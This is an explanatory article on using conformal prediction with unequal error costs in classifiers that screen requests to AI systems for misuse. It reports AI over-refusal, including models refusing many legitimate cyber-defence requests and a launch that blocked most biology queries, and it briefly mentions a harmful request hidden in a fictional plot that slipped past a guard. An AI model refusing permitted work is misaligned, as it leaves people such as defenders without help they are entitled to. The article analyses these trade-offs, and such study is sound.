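# Conformal prediction with unequal error costs for classifiers that detect misuse requests

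## Misuse classifiers, their two errors and the conformal method

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for expressing how uncertain a model is about its answer. An ordinary classifier picks one label for an input, while a conformal classifier returns a set of labels. The method guarantees that the set contains the correct label with a probability the user chooses in advance, for example 90%. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but the sets will be large.

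A misuse classifier screens requests to an AI system before the system answers them. It scores each request for several kinds of misuse, such as fraud or biological weapons, and for a benign category. Companies use these classifiers because some users can still get around an AI system's training to refuse harmful requests. The classifiers make two kinds of error, letting harmful requests through and blocking harmless ones, and the two are rarely equally serious. Standard conformal prediction does not account for that difference. Researchers have since proposed several ways to do so, but they have mostly tested them on images, clinical data and tables. How well the results carry over to requests is an open question, because requests change over time and some users try to fool the classifier.

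### What the classifier takes in and returns

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a current example, a guard model from Astroware AI with publicly downloadable weights. The model takes only the text of a user's prompt and returns a verdict of safe or unsafe, the policy category that fits best, a confidence for that category, and any other categories that apply. The application using the guard then allows the prompt, blocks it, asks the user to clarify, or escalates it to a human or a stronger model.

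The taxonomy has 29 harmful policies in 12 clusters. One cluster covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, another covers offensive cyber activity, and a third covers fraud, social engineering and disinformation. Others include self-harm, privacy violations, copyright infringement and a catch-all. The developers divided the taxonomy further into 2,940 subcategories, including harmless topics, and used these to generate training prompts. For each harmful subcategory, they also wrote a benign counterpart with the same topic and vocabulary. For example, the word "accelerant" can appear in both a request for help with arson and a fire investigator's question, so the guard has to learn to distinguish them by intent.

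Conformal prediction needs a score for every label, including the benign one, and not just a best category and a confidence. Some guards supply these scores directly. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that scores each of 14 harm categories and a "benign" label, then converts each score into a probability. It returns the set of labels whose probability reaches 0.5, or the single most probable label if none does. Its developers chose 0.5 as the natural midpoint, and that choice isn't tied to how often the set omits the correct category. Conformal prediction instead computes the cut-off from data in a way that ties it to how often this error occurs.

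For simplicity, we assume throughout that each request has exactly one true label and that the classifier's probabilities add up to one. Real requests can involve two kinds of misuse at once, and the operator then has to choose one as the label, perhaps the more serious.

### Who pays for a miss and who pays for an over-refusal

A miss here is a harmful request that the system answers, and an over-refusal is a benign request that it refuses. Zaratiana and colleagues reviewed GLiGuard's mistakes by hand and found both kinds. The model flagged a question about the least enjoyable part of family gatherings as hate, and the fragment "Her email inbox." as a privacy violation. It let through a request that hid a software vulnerability inside the plot of a cyberpunk novel, and another for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent.

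Reducing one error tends to increase the other. GLiGuard's developers tried a stricter rule, under which a prompt counts as unsafe if the model either labels it unsafe overall or assigns it any harm category. On two benchmarks of plainly harmful or adversarial prompts, the rule raised F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms, by 4.3 and 3.2 points. On OpenAI's moderation data, where more prompts are borderline, F1 fell by 4.0 points. Whether the stricter rule is better depends on the cost of each error, which F1 does not take into account.

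A miss mostly harms people who never used the system: the target of the fraud, the hospital whose network an intruder shuts down, or in the worst case a whole population exposed to a pathogen. An over-refusal first harms the user. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the AI developer Anthropic defends its decision to launch its model Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. The company expected many false positives and knew that legitimate biologists, whose requests went to a less capable model, would find this frustrating. It accepted this because it judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. It made a milder version of the same choice for computer security. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, a new classifier flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

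Anthropic charges users for certain requests that its classifiers stop before any output appears, including those stopped by the biology classifier, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. A biologist whose request the classifier wrongly stops can therefore pay for a refusal. The developer loses goodwill too. Fortune (2026) reported a backlash from open-source researchers and AI safety experts over Fable 5's safeguards on frontier AI development, after which the company agreed to make those safeguards visible and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff".

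Over-refusal can also cause the kind of harm the classifier is meant to prevent. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, analysed 2,390 exchanges between language models and student teams at a national cyber-defence competition in the United States, where students protect live systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a defender, so every refusal was an over-refusal. The models refused 12.2% of requests overall and 43.8% of requests to harden a system against attack. They never refused log analysis, a defensive job with little attack vocabulary. Because the models themselves refused and the setting was a contest, these percentages are weak evidence about how a separate classifier would behave on ordinary traffic. The study does show that a refusal can leave a system undefended, so treating over-refusal as a mere annoyance will sometimes underestimate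 its harm.

HaloGuard's developers sort their policies into four risk tiers. Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons are in the critical tier, with zero tolerance and little room for benign exceptions. Offensive cyber activity is one tier down, fraud is in the moderate tier, and hate speech is in a tier where the developers worry most about false alarms. The tiers influence the training data and the choice of operating point, but the guard still outputs only safe or unsafe.

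The running example is an invented service that receives 1,000,000 requests a day and uses a classifier with four labels. A category's base rate is the share of all requests that belong to it.

| Category | Requests a day (invented) | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 990,000 | 99% |
| Fraud | 6,000 | 0.6% |
| Computer intrusion | 3,900 | 0.39% |
| Biological weapons | 100 | 0.01% |

### The split conformal procedure

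Including the most probable labels until their probabilities add up to 90% works only if the classifier's probabilities are reliable, and often they are not. Achintalwar, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Detectors for Safe and Reliable LLMs*, found that the harm detectors they built at IBM were overconfident, especially on text unlike the headlines and social media posts they were trained on. Conformal prediction accounts for this by measuring, on labelled examples, how inaccurate the probabilities are.

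The most common version is split conformal prediction, named for splitting the data into one part for training the model and another for setting the threshold. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) gives the general form. For a misuse classifier, the method works as follows.

1. Train the classifier, then leave it alone. Collect a calibration set: *n* requests with known labels that played no part in the training.
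2. Choose a nonconformity score, a number that says how badly a label fits a request. A simple choice, which *SAFER* (2025) sets out for classification, is one minus the probability that the classifier gives to the label. Compute this score for the true label of each calibration request.
3. Choose an error level α, such as 0.1 for 90% coverage. Sort the *n* scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold *q*.
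4. When a new request arrives, compute the score of every possible label. The prediction set consists of all labels that score at or below *q*.

Take *n* = 19 and α = 0.1. Then (19 + 1) × 0.9 is exactly 18, and the threshold is the 18th smallest score. Suppose the 19 calibration scores, again invented, are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.07, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.22, 0.27, 0.33, 0.41, 0.52, 0.64, 0.80 and 0.93. The 18th is 0.80. A label enters the set if one minus its probability is at most 0.80, in other words if the classifier gives it a probability of at least 0.20. Three new requests might come out like this:

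| Request | Benign | Fraud | Intrusion | Biological weapons | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verse for a birthday card | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.008 | 0.002 | {benign} |
| Letter in a bank's name asking customers to confirm their details | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.01 | {benign, fraud} |
| Question about keeping a bacterial culture stable | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.15 | {benign} |

The third row is the worrying one because the set leaves out biological weapons, even though the classifier gives that label a probability of 15%, which most people would consider alarming. The label is excluded because 0.15 is less than 0.20, the threshold that this form of the procedure applies to every label.

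The score can be chosen freely. Angelopoulos and his co-authors use the negative of the probability, which gives identical sets because subtracting a constant from every score moves the threshold by the same amount. Other scores give different sets, some much more useful than others. The coverage guarantee holds for all of them, so the score can later include costs.

### Why the set contains the true label

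The proof needs only an argument about ranks. Let *S*₁ to *S*ₙ be the calibration scores, and let *S*ₙ₊₁ be the score of the new request's true label. We don't know *S*ₙ₊₁ because we don't yet know the true label. But the true label is in the prediction set exactly when *S*ₙ₊₁ ≤ *q*, so we need the probability of that event. We assume for now that no two scores are equal.

The event *S*ₙ₊₁ ≤ *q* happens exactly when the new score is among the *k* smallest of all *n* + 1 scores. If it is, at most *k* − 1 calibration scores lie below it, so *q*, the *k*th smallest calibration score, lies above it. If it is not, at least *k* calibration scores lie below it, including *q*.

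Second, suppose the calibration requests and the new request are exchangeable. This means that shuffling them would leave their joint distribution unchanged, so every order of arrival is equally likely. The classifier is fixed and every score comes from the same formula, so the scores are exchangeable too. The new score is therefore equally likely to hold any of the *n* + 1 positions in the line, and the probability that it holds one of the first *k* is *k*/(*n* + 1).

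Third, *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, so *k*/(*n* + 1) is at least 1 − α. This gives the guarantee:

P(true label is in the set) ≥ 1 − α.

Rounding up adds less than one to *k*, so the probability also stays below 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1). Ties between scores can raise coverage above this upper limit but cannot lower it below 1 − α. In the worked example, coverage requires the new score to be among the 18 smallest of 20, so it is exactly 90%.

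The "+ 1" in the formula accounts for the new request, and leaving it out can push coverage below the target. With 20 calibration requests, the plain 90% point is the 18th score, and a new score falls at or below that only 18 times in 21, or 85.7%. The conformal formula uses the 19th score and gets 90.5%. With eight calibration requests and α = 0.1, the formula gives the ninth score, which doesn't exist, so the procedure has to return every label for every request. Excluding any label requires at least 1/α − 1 calibration requests, which is nine for 90% coverage and 999 for 99.9%.

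### Where exchangeability enters

The second step of the proof depends only on exchangeability, so the argument holds regardless of how accurate the classifier is or what the requests look like. Independent draws from one unchanging source are exchangeable, and so is a random sample without replacement from a fixed pool. For example, the guarantee applies if the operator of the invented service picks 20 requests at random from one day's log, labels 19 of them and builds a prediction set for the twentieth.

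The exchangeability assumption is easy to break. If an operator calibrated on the requests used to train the classifier, the scores would be too small, because models fit their training data better than new data, and the threshold would be too low. Requests from a safety corpus would not be exchangeable with live requests either, because harmful prompts make up 35.0% of the 1,259,451 records behind *HaloGuard 1.0* but only 1% of the invented traffic. Even last month's requests are not exchangeable with today's if users have changed their habits or attackers have found a new trick.

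The conformal guarantee also applies to the label that the labelling process would assign, even if that label is wrong. Among GLiGuard's apparent false alarms, Zaratiana and colleagues found a request for a hit man that the benchmark had labelled safe. They also found harmless fragments labelled unsafe, apparently because annotators had judged them by the surrounding conversation.

### What "marginal" leaves open

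The probability in the guarantee is called marginal coverage because it averages over the random draws of the calibration set and the new request. Coverage can therefore fall below the guaranteed level for a particular calibration set or for some kinds of request.

The first means that a particular calibration set can, by chance, give coverage below the target. For independent requests without tied scores, a threshold set from 19 calibration requests gives long-run coverage that varies around 90%, with a standard deviation across calibration sets of about 6.5 percentage points. With 999 calibration requests, the standard deviation is about one point. Nineteen requests are enough to illustrate the arithmetic but too few for running a service.

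The second average matters more for misuse. At 90% marginal coverage, the invented service may leave the true label out of the set for 100,000 requests a day, and it receives only 10,000 harmful ones. A classifier that put nearly all its probability on "benign" for every request would practically always yield the set {benign}. It would reach 99% marginal coverage while leaving out every fraud, intrusion and biological weapons label. The calibration set gives little protection, since a random sample of 19 requests contains no harmful ones about 83% of the time. Requiring 90% coverage within each category separately (class-conditional coverage) fixes this problem but requires more labelled examples of rare harms.

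Work on harmful text has used conformal sets mainly to find uncertain cases. Achintalwar and colleagues applied them to a two-label detector of implicit hate speech after users in an IBM laboratory had complained of many false positives. The detector returned {hate}, {not hate} or both, and abstained when it returned both. On the remaining texts its F1 score rose by 3%. Part of this gain is expected, since the texts removed are the hard ones. More recently, Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, tested a related method on safety prompts that they had rewritten adversarially. They had in mind monitors that pass some inputs to a human or a stronger model. Both methods treat leaving out the harm label and leaving out the benign label as equally bad.

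Unequal costs can enter at three places. An inclusion cost is the penalty for putting a given label in the set, so adding "biological weapons" to a harmless question can be penalized more than adding "fraud". A miss weight is the penalty for leaving out a given true label, so missing a true "biological weapons" label counts as a worse failure than missing a true "fraud" label. An action loss is the penalty for answering, refusing or escalating a request given its true category, and it applies to the operator's decision after the set is produced.

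## Charging for labels wrongly included in the set

An operator can penalize including labels and still keep the coverage guarantee. The operator assigns each label an inclusion penalty, then looks for the prediction sets with the lowest total penalty that contain the true label 90% of the time. Researchers call this approach utility-directed conformal prediction. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) prove in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* that any method guaranteeing coverage for all exchangeable data is a conformal method with some nonconformity score. An operator who wants to keep the guarantee therefore has to build the penalties into the score.

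### The cheapest sets for a given coverage

Let *l*(*y*) be the inclusion cost of label *y*. For a misuse classifier, this could be the minutes a reviewer needs to rule the category out, or the harm to a wrongly suspected user. In the invented service, let the inclusion cost be 1 for "benign", 2 for fraud, 2 for intrusion and 10 for biological weapons. The last is highest because only specialists, who are scarce, can judge a biology question. "Benign" needs a cost above zero because a label with zero cost would enter every set. Only the relative sizes of the costs matter.

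The operator wants the sets *C*(*X*) that

minimise E[ sum of *l*(*y*) over the labels *y* in *C*(*X*) ], subject to P(*Y* is in *C*(*X*)) ≥ 1 − α.

Suppose for now that the true probabilities *p*(*y*|*x*) are known. Adding label *y* to the set for request *x* costs *l*(*y*) and raises the chance of covering that request by *p*(*y*|*x*). The ratio *p*(*y*|*x*)/*l*(*y*) is then the coverage the operator gets per unit of cost, and the sensible way to spend is to take the best value first. The optimal rule is to include *y* whenever

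*p*(*y*|*x*)/*l*(*y*) ≥ *t*,

with one threshold *t* for all requests and all labels, chosen so that coverage is exactly 1 − α.

The proof is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best test between two hypotheses, which Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, restate and prove for prediction sets. Compare the ratio rule with any rival that also reaches coverage 1 − α. Labels that both include cancel out. A label that only the ratio rule includes has a ratio of at least *t*, so its price is at most *p*(*y*|*x*)/*t*. A label that only the rival includes has a ratio below *t*, so its price is more than *p*(*y*|*x*)/*t*. Averaging over requests gives

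cost of ratio rule − cost of rival ≤ (1/*t*) × (coverage of ratio rule − coverage of rival).

The ratio rule has coverage of exactly 1 − α and the competing rule has at least that much, so the right-hand side is zero or negative and the competing rule can't have a lower penalty.

For the letter in a bank's name from the earlier table, the ratios are 0.55 for benign, 0.15 for fraud, 0.07 for intrusion and 0.001 for biological weapons. With *t* = 0.05, the set is {benign, fraud, intrusion}. This threshold is equivalent to requiring a probability of at least 5% for benign, 10% for fraud and intrusion, and 50% for biological weapons.

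If all penalties are equal, the ratio is just the probability and the rule produces the ordinary split conformal sets. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (2016) covers this case, in which the sets with the lowest average penalty are those with the fewest labels on average. The lemma also allows penalties that depend on the request, so an operator could set a higher penalty for wrongly including a misuse label for a verified biologist than for an anonymous account.

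The penalty can also apply only to wrong labels. A label is wrong with probability 1 − *p*(*y*|*x*), so its expected penalty is *l*(*y*)(1 − *p*(*y*|*x*)), and the ratio of its probability to its expected penalty is its odds divided by *l*(*y*). For improbable labels, as harm categories usually are, this ratio is nearly the same as when every included label is penalized.

The lemma assumes that the operator knows the distribution and can set *t* exactly. Tibshirani and colleagues have a version for any number of calibration requests. They measure the size of a set with any chosen weights on the labels, and score each label by the inverse of its density relative to those weights. They show that no method that guarantees coverage for all exchangeable data has a smaller expected size than the one using this score. If the weights are the error costs *l*(*y*), the score is *l*(*y*)/*p*(*y*|*x*),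 which ranks labels just as the ratio does. The result still requires the true probabilities, and ties between scores must be broken at random.

### Which end of the list the threshold comes from

In practice the operator has only the classifier's estimates and has to set *t* from the calibration set. The ratio is high when a label fits well, so *t* comes from the bottom of the sorted list of ratios. It is easy to take it from the top by mistake, because nonconformity scores are high when a label fits badly and their threshold comes from the top.

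Ding and colleagues deal with this by putting a minus sign in front of a ratio of the same kind. The negated ratio is an ordinary nonconformity score, and the usual procedure takes the one in position *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting from the smallest. The *k*th smallest negated ratio is the *k*th largest ratio, which is in position *n* + 1 − *k* from the bottom. That number equals (*n* + 1)α rounded down. So:

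*t* = the ratio in position ⌊(*n* + 1)α⌋, counting from the smallest,

where each calibration request contributes one ratio, the one for its true label. If the position comes out as zero, every label has to go in.

With *n* = 19 and α = 0.1, the position is 2. When all prices are 1, the 19 ratios are one minus the scores listed earlier. The two smallest are 0.07 and 0.20, so *t* is 0.20, as before. An operator who instead took the 18th smallest ratio, as with the ordinary score, would get *t* = 0.98. A new request's ratio would reach that threshold only if it were among the two largest of the 20 ratios, so coverage would be 10% instead of the intended 90%.

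Errors in the classifier's probabilities don't affect coverage, but the sets have the lowest possible cost only if those probabilities are correct.

### A penalty with a dial

Small probabilities are hard to estimate, and dividing makes this worse. If a classifier gives biological weapons a probability of 0.0005 when the right figure is 0.005, the ratio is ten times too small. A milder option adds the price to the score:

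*s*(*x*, *y*) = 1 − *p̂*(*y*|*x*) + λ*l*(*y*),

where *p̂* is the classifier's estimate and λ is a number of zero or more. In this form the same mistake shifts the score by only 0.0045. With λ = 0 the sets are the ordinary ones, and as λ grows, price counts for more and probability for less. The penalty also works with other base scores, so an operator who already uses one can keep it.

Theory doesn't determine λ, so the operator tries several values on labelled requests and keeps the one whose sets have the lowest average cost. The threshold must then be computed from labelled requests that weren't used to choose λ. For any λ, a calibration set can by chance give a threshold that is too low, which makes the sets smaller and lowers their average cost. If the same requests were used for both steps, choosing the λ with the lowest average cost would tend to select one of these low thresholds,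 and coverage would fall below the target.

Coverage can drop a lot when the operator chooses among several values of λ. Suppose ten values of λ gave ten independent thresholds, each from 19 calibration requests, and the operator picked the threshold with the lowest coverage. Coverage would average about 78%, compared with 90% for each threshold alone. In practice, the thresholds come from the same requests and are similar, so the drop is usually smaller. Larger calibration sets reduce it further.

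Fresh data fix the problem but leave less labelled data for the other steps. Liang, Zhu and Barber (2024), in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*, study the closely related problem of choosing the model with the smallest sets from several trained models. They point out that a further split is a drawback when labelled data are scarce, and offer methods that choose and calibrate on the same data while keeping a finite-sample guarantee. Misuse requests are usually scarce, and 10,000 randomly chosen requests to the invented service would include roughly one about biological weapons.

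### When several categories lead to the same response

The cost of a set often differs from the sum of its labels' costs, which we have used so far. Suppose one abuse reviewer handles both fraud and intrusion, and spends two minutes on a request whether the set contains one of those labels or both. Adding intrusion to a set that already contains fraud then adds no cost. Suppose also that a biology reviewer takes two minutes and that "benign" has a cost of 1.

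Utility-directed conformal prediction handles such costs with a greedy ordering. It starts from the empty set and repeatedly adds the label with the most probability per unit of *extra* cost, given the labels already in the set. If adding one label reduces another's extra cost to zero, the method adds that other label immediately. To turn the ordering into a score, the operator can give each label the total probability of the labels added before it, except that a label whose extra cost fell to zero gets the same score as the label that caused this. The usual calibration then gives the usual guarantee, because the score is still a fixed function of the request and the label.

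Greedy ordering doesn't always find the set with the lowest cost. Suppose a request has probabilities of 0.40 for benign, 0.21 for biological weapons, 0.20 for fraud and 0.19 for intrusion, and the set must cover 75% of the probability. After benign, the greedy step adds biological weapons because 0.21/2 is greater than the 0.20/2 for fraud. But fraud and intrusion share a reviewer, so together they add 0.39 for the same two minutes. The greedy order has to add fraud as well to reach 75%, which requires both reviewers and brings the cost to 5, while {benign, fraud, intrusion} covers 79% at a cost of 3.

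If each category leads to exactly one response, the operator can apply the ratio rule to responses, dividing the total probability of a response's categories by its price. When responses overlap, for example because an intrusion at a laboratory needs both reviewers, the categories no longer divide into separate groups. Trying every set is feasible for four labels, which have 16 subsets, but HaloGuard's 29 harmful policies plus a benign label have more than a billion, so the operator needs the greedy shortcut.

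An exact solution exists for some costs. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (Wang, Sun and Dobriban, 2026) charges a fixed amount for any set with more than one label, because a person usually has to step in then, plus a small amount per label. The paper shows that the problem can be solved separately for each request. The best set minimizes its cost minus a weight times the total probability of its labels. As the weight rises, the best set gains labels and never loses any. A label's score is the weight at which it first enters the set.

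For the bank letter, let the fixed charge for a set with more than one label be 1, and let each label cost 0.1. The set {benign} costs 0.1 and covers 0.55. Adding fraud costs 1.1 more and raises coverage by 0.30, or 3.67 per unit of coverage. Adding both fraud and intrusion costs 1.2 more and raises coverage by 0.44, or 2.73 per unit. The two-label set is therefore never the best choice, and the best set goes straight from one label to three. This makes sense for a service that sends every ambiguous request to a reviewer, because a third label adds little work once the reviewer has to look at the request.

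### Tests on images

Utility-directed conformal prediction provably keeps the standard coverage guarantee. It was tested at α = 0.1 on four image collections: CIFAR-100 and ImageNet (everyday objects and animals), iNaturalist (wild plants and animals), and the Fitzpatrick collection (skin conditions). The reported decision losses were significantly lower than with standard conformal sets. The skin images are the closest of the four to misuse detection, because wrongly listing a serious disease has consequences for the patient, but none of the collections contains text or attempts to evade the classifier.

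Wang and colleagues also tested on images, using two versions of ImageNet and a set of tissue images, and added multiple-choice questions answered by language models. Compared with scores designed for small sets, theirs increased the share of single-label sets, sometimes by over 20%, with little effect on the average size. In a misuse service, reviewers would then have fewer requests to read. However, the share of single-label sets does not depend on which labels they contain, and a wrong {benign} is the most harmful set.

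Any comparison by total inclusion cost has the same gap. A method can lower the total by leaving out high-cost labels. If those labels are rare, marginal coverage will barely change, so a test on misuse requests would have to report coverage for each harm category alongside the reduction in cost.

### How a high price removes a grave category

Raising a label's cost in this method makes the label less likely to be included in the set, so an operator who gives biological weapons the highest cost because it is the most serious category gets the opposite of the intended effect. This can be seen by comparing three costs for that label, with the others held at 1, on a request with probabilities of 0.90 for benign, 0.06 for fraud, 0.035 for intrusion and 0.005 for biological weapons.

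| Label | Ratio, biological weapons priced at 1 | Priced at 10 | Priced at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Fraud | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Intrusion | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Biological weapons | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.25 |

Suppose a very strict coverage target lowers the threshold to 0.004. The set contains all four labels when the penalty for wrong inclusion is 1, but raising the penalty to 10 removes the biological weapons label.

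If the penalty for wrongly including the biological weapons label removes it from a set, recalibrating the threshold won't restore it. Each calibration request contributes only the ratio for its true label, and a calibration set of 100,000 would contain about ten requests about biological weapons. Changing that label's penalty can therefore move the threshold by at most about ten places in the sorted list of ratios.

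Assigning a cost of 10 to every harm category is worse. With 19 benign calibration requests, the threshold in the running example stays at 0.20, so a harm label would need a probability of 2 to be included, and no set would ever contain one. The marginal guarantee would still hold because harmful requests are only 1% of the traffic. The penalised score also excludes every harm label, because with λ = 0.1 the penalty alone is 1.0, which is above the threshold of 0.90.

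The penalty for leaving out a true label enters the method only through the coverage target, and it is the same for every category. The method includes *y* when *p*(*y*|*x*)/*l*(*y*) ≥ *t*, which is equivalent to *p*(*y*|*x*) × (1/*t*) ≥ *l*(*y*), so 1/*t* acts as the penalty. At *t* = 0.20, the penalty is 5 for both a missed fraud request and a missed biological weapons request.

The ordinary theory of decisions with two labels keeps the two costs apart. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, a benchmark on tabular data such as credit and fraud records, give the standard rule: raise the alarm when its probability is at least

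cost of a false alarm / (cost of a miss + cost of a false alarm).

The probability needed to justify an alarm rises with the cost of a false alarm and falls with the cost of a miss. At a probability of 0.005, an alarm is justified only if a miss costs at least 199 times as much as a false alarm. The ratio rule that charges only for wrong labels has the same form, with *l*(*y*) as the cost of a false alarm and 1/*t* as the cost of a miss. An operator who sets a high *l*(*y*) for biological weapons because of their gravity therefore raises the probability needed to include that label instead of lowering it.

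The last column of the table shows a workaround, which is to set the inclusion cost of the biological weapons label to 0.02. At the ordinary threshold of 0.20, the set then includes the label for every request to which the classifier gives at least a 0.4% probability of biological weapons. The birthday verse, at 0.2%, does not get the label, but the letter in the bank's name, at 1%, now does. This requires the operator to record that suspecting someone of making a biological weapon costs a fiftieth as much as suspecting them of fraud. Any later calculation that uses the inclusion costs, such as the choice of λ, would include that false figure. A miss weight avoids the problem because it multiplies the probability, as in one of the scores that Ding and colleagues propose, while the inclusion cost still divides it.

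## Weighting coverage towards harmful categories

The invented service can reach a 95% marginal target without covering a single harmful request. If its sets contain "benign" for 96% of the benign requests and never contain the right category for a harmful one, marginal coverage is 0.96 × 0.99 = 95.04%. (A miss in this section is a harmful request whose true category is absent from its prediction set.)

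Writing marginal coverage as an average over categories shows the cause:

marginal coverage = sum over *y* of *p*(*y*) × (coverage of category *y*),

where *p*(*y*) is the base rate. Biological weapons have a weight of 0.0001, so losing the whole category lowers the total by a hundredth of a percentage point. Inclusion costs leave these weights unchanged. An operator who cares more about some misses than others has to change the target itself, either by setting one for each category or by choosing new weights for the average.

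### A separate threshold for each category

Class-conditional calibration runs the split conformal procedure once per category. Category *y* has *n*<sub>y</sub> calibration requests and its own error level α<sub>y</sub>. Its threshold is the score in position ⌈(*n*<sub>y</sub> + 1)(1 − α<sub>y</sub>)⌉ among the scores of that category's requests alone. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proves that

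P(*y* is in the set, given that the true label is *y*) ≥ 1 − α<sub>y</sub>.

The proof is the earlier rank argument applied within one category. The categories can have different error levels, which Vovk motivates with a spam filter, where blocking a genuine email does much more harm than letting spam through. In a misuse classifier, letting a harmful request through is usually worse than blocking a legitimate one.

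Requests need to be exchangeable only within each category, so the operator can label far more harmful requests than a random sample would contain. But if reviewers collect these by reading what the classifier flagged, the calibration set lacks the harmful requests that the classifier missed. The thresholds are then too strict, and true coverage falls below the target.

Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (*Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, 2023) point out that the minimum of 1/α − 1 calibration requests now applies to each category separately. If a category has fewer, every prediction set includes its label. The last column below gives the number of random requests that the invented service would have to label to reach the minimum.

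| Category | Error level | Fewest calibration requests | Random requests to label (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 5% | 19 | 19 |
| Fraud | 5% | 19 | 3,200 |
| Intrusion | 1% | 99 | 25,000 |
| Biological weapons | 1% | 99 | 990,000 |
| Biological weapons | 0.1% | 999 | 10 million |

If an operator has only 60 calibration examples about biological weapons and asks for a 1% error level, every prediction set will include the biological weapons label. The guarantee holds, but the label carries no information. The lowest error level that 60 examples can support is 1/61, or about 1.6%.

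With 99 examples, the minimum for a 1% target miss rate, the threshold is the highest score in the category. A single harmless fragment mislabelled "biological weapons" would score near 1, and the label would then appear in nearly every prediction set. Coverage also varies between calibration sets, and the category's true miss rate exceeds 2% in about 13.5% of them. Ruling this out for a given calibration set requires a stronger guarantee and more data.

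Suppose calibration now gives minimum probabilities of 0.40 for benign, 0.10 for fraud, 0.03 for intrusion and 0.005 for biological weapons. The question about the bacterial culture, with probabilities of 0.62, 0.05, 0.18 and 0.15, gets the set {benign, intrusion, biological weapons} instead of the {benign} it got with the single threshold. The letter in a bank's name has a 1% probability of biological weapons and now gets all four labels, which is a drawback of setting a low threshold for the gravest category.

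*Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* proves that, for given error levels, setting a separate threshold on each category's true probability gives the smallest average sets and the lowest chance of wrongly including each label. If the error levels are generous, some requests can fall below every threshold and get an empty set. An empty set means that the request resembles none of the categories, so it is not a reason to treat the request as benign.

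Categories with too few examples to set their own thresholds can pool them. "Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes" (Ding et al., 2023) groups categories whose scores have similar distributions and computes one threshold per group. The guarantee then covers the group as a whole, not each category in it. A category with too few examples to be grouped gets the marginal threshold instead. In the invented service, biological weapons would be such a category, so it would get the marginal threshold again.

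### Tests on mail, tables and molecules

Vovk's experiment is the closest to misuse requests because it used real messages. The data were 4,601 emails from a standard collection, about two in five of them spam, described by features such as the share of dollar signs in the text. With one threshold for both labels and an error level of 5%, the prediction sets left out the true label for 9.06% of spam and 3.64% of genuine mail, on average over eight random splits. With a separate threshold for each label, the rates were 5.15% and 5.10%, but the share of messages whose sets contained both labels rose from 0.41% to 1.15%.

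The failure gets worse as the class gets rarer, and spam is not rare in that collection. A July 2026 benchmark by Singh and colleagues used 15 public two-label tables on subjects including credit default, card fraud, hospital readmission and truck failures. The rarer label made up between 0.17% and 30% of the rows. They trained seven kinds of model with three ways of adjusting the probabilities and ten random splits, 3,150 runs in all, and always targeted 90% coverage.

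With marginal calibration, the prediction sets contained the rarer label an average of only 30.5% of the time when it was the true label. The worst case was a dataset on the air-pressure systems of heavy trucks, where 1.7% of the rows were failures and the sets from gradient-boosted models covered 0.8% of those failures. Class-conditional calibration raised coverage of the rarer label to 89.8% on the truck data and to 92.2% on average across the tables.

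Singh and colleagues let the system act alone when a prediction set held exactly one label and sent every other case to a human reviewer, so higher coverage meant more work for reviewers. They gave a missed positive a weight of 10 and a false alarm a weight of 1. They also tested a cost-controlled version that sends more cases to reviewers, and compared all of these with a plain probability threshold tuned to the two weights.

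| Method | Coverage of rarer label | Labels per set | Cases sent to people | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-tuned threshold, no sets | 80.0% | 1.00 | 0% | 0.340 |
| Marginal calibration | 30.5% | 1.04 | 12.5% | 0.413 |
| Class-conditional calibration | 92.2% | 1.36 | 38.3% | 0.143 |
| Cost-controlled version | 97.7% | 1.71 | 71.9% | 0.021 |

The last column seems to leave out the reviewers' time. Reviewing 71.9% of cases at a cost of 0.05 each would add 0.036, which is more than the 0.021 listed. Adding a review cost to each row changes the ranking. The cost-controlled version has the lowest total cost when a review costs less than about 0.36, plain class-conditional sets have the lowest from there to about 0.51, and the tuned threshold, which uses no reviewers, has the lowest above that.

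Singh and colleagues also report a saving of 38.6% over the tuned threshold at a review price of 0.5, with average costs of 0.313 for their method and 0.510 for the threshold. However, their table lists the threshold's average cost as 0.340, so the savings are much less certain than the coverage results. The main cost calculation also assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, although the paper finds that savings persist as long as reviewers are wrong in fewer than 18% of cases.

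None of the tables contains text or has more than two labels. If the hypothetical service sent 38.3% of requests to human reviewers, they would receive 383,000 a day. A classifier that separates harmful from benign requests better would send fewer, but the benchmark provides no way to estimate how many.

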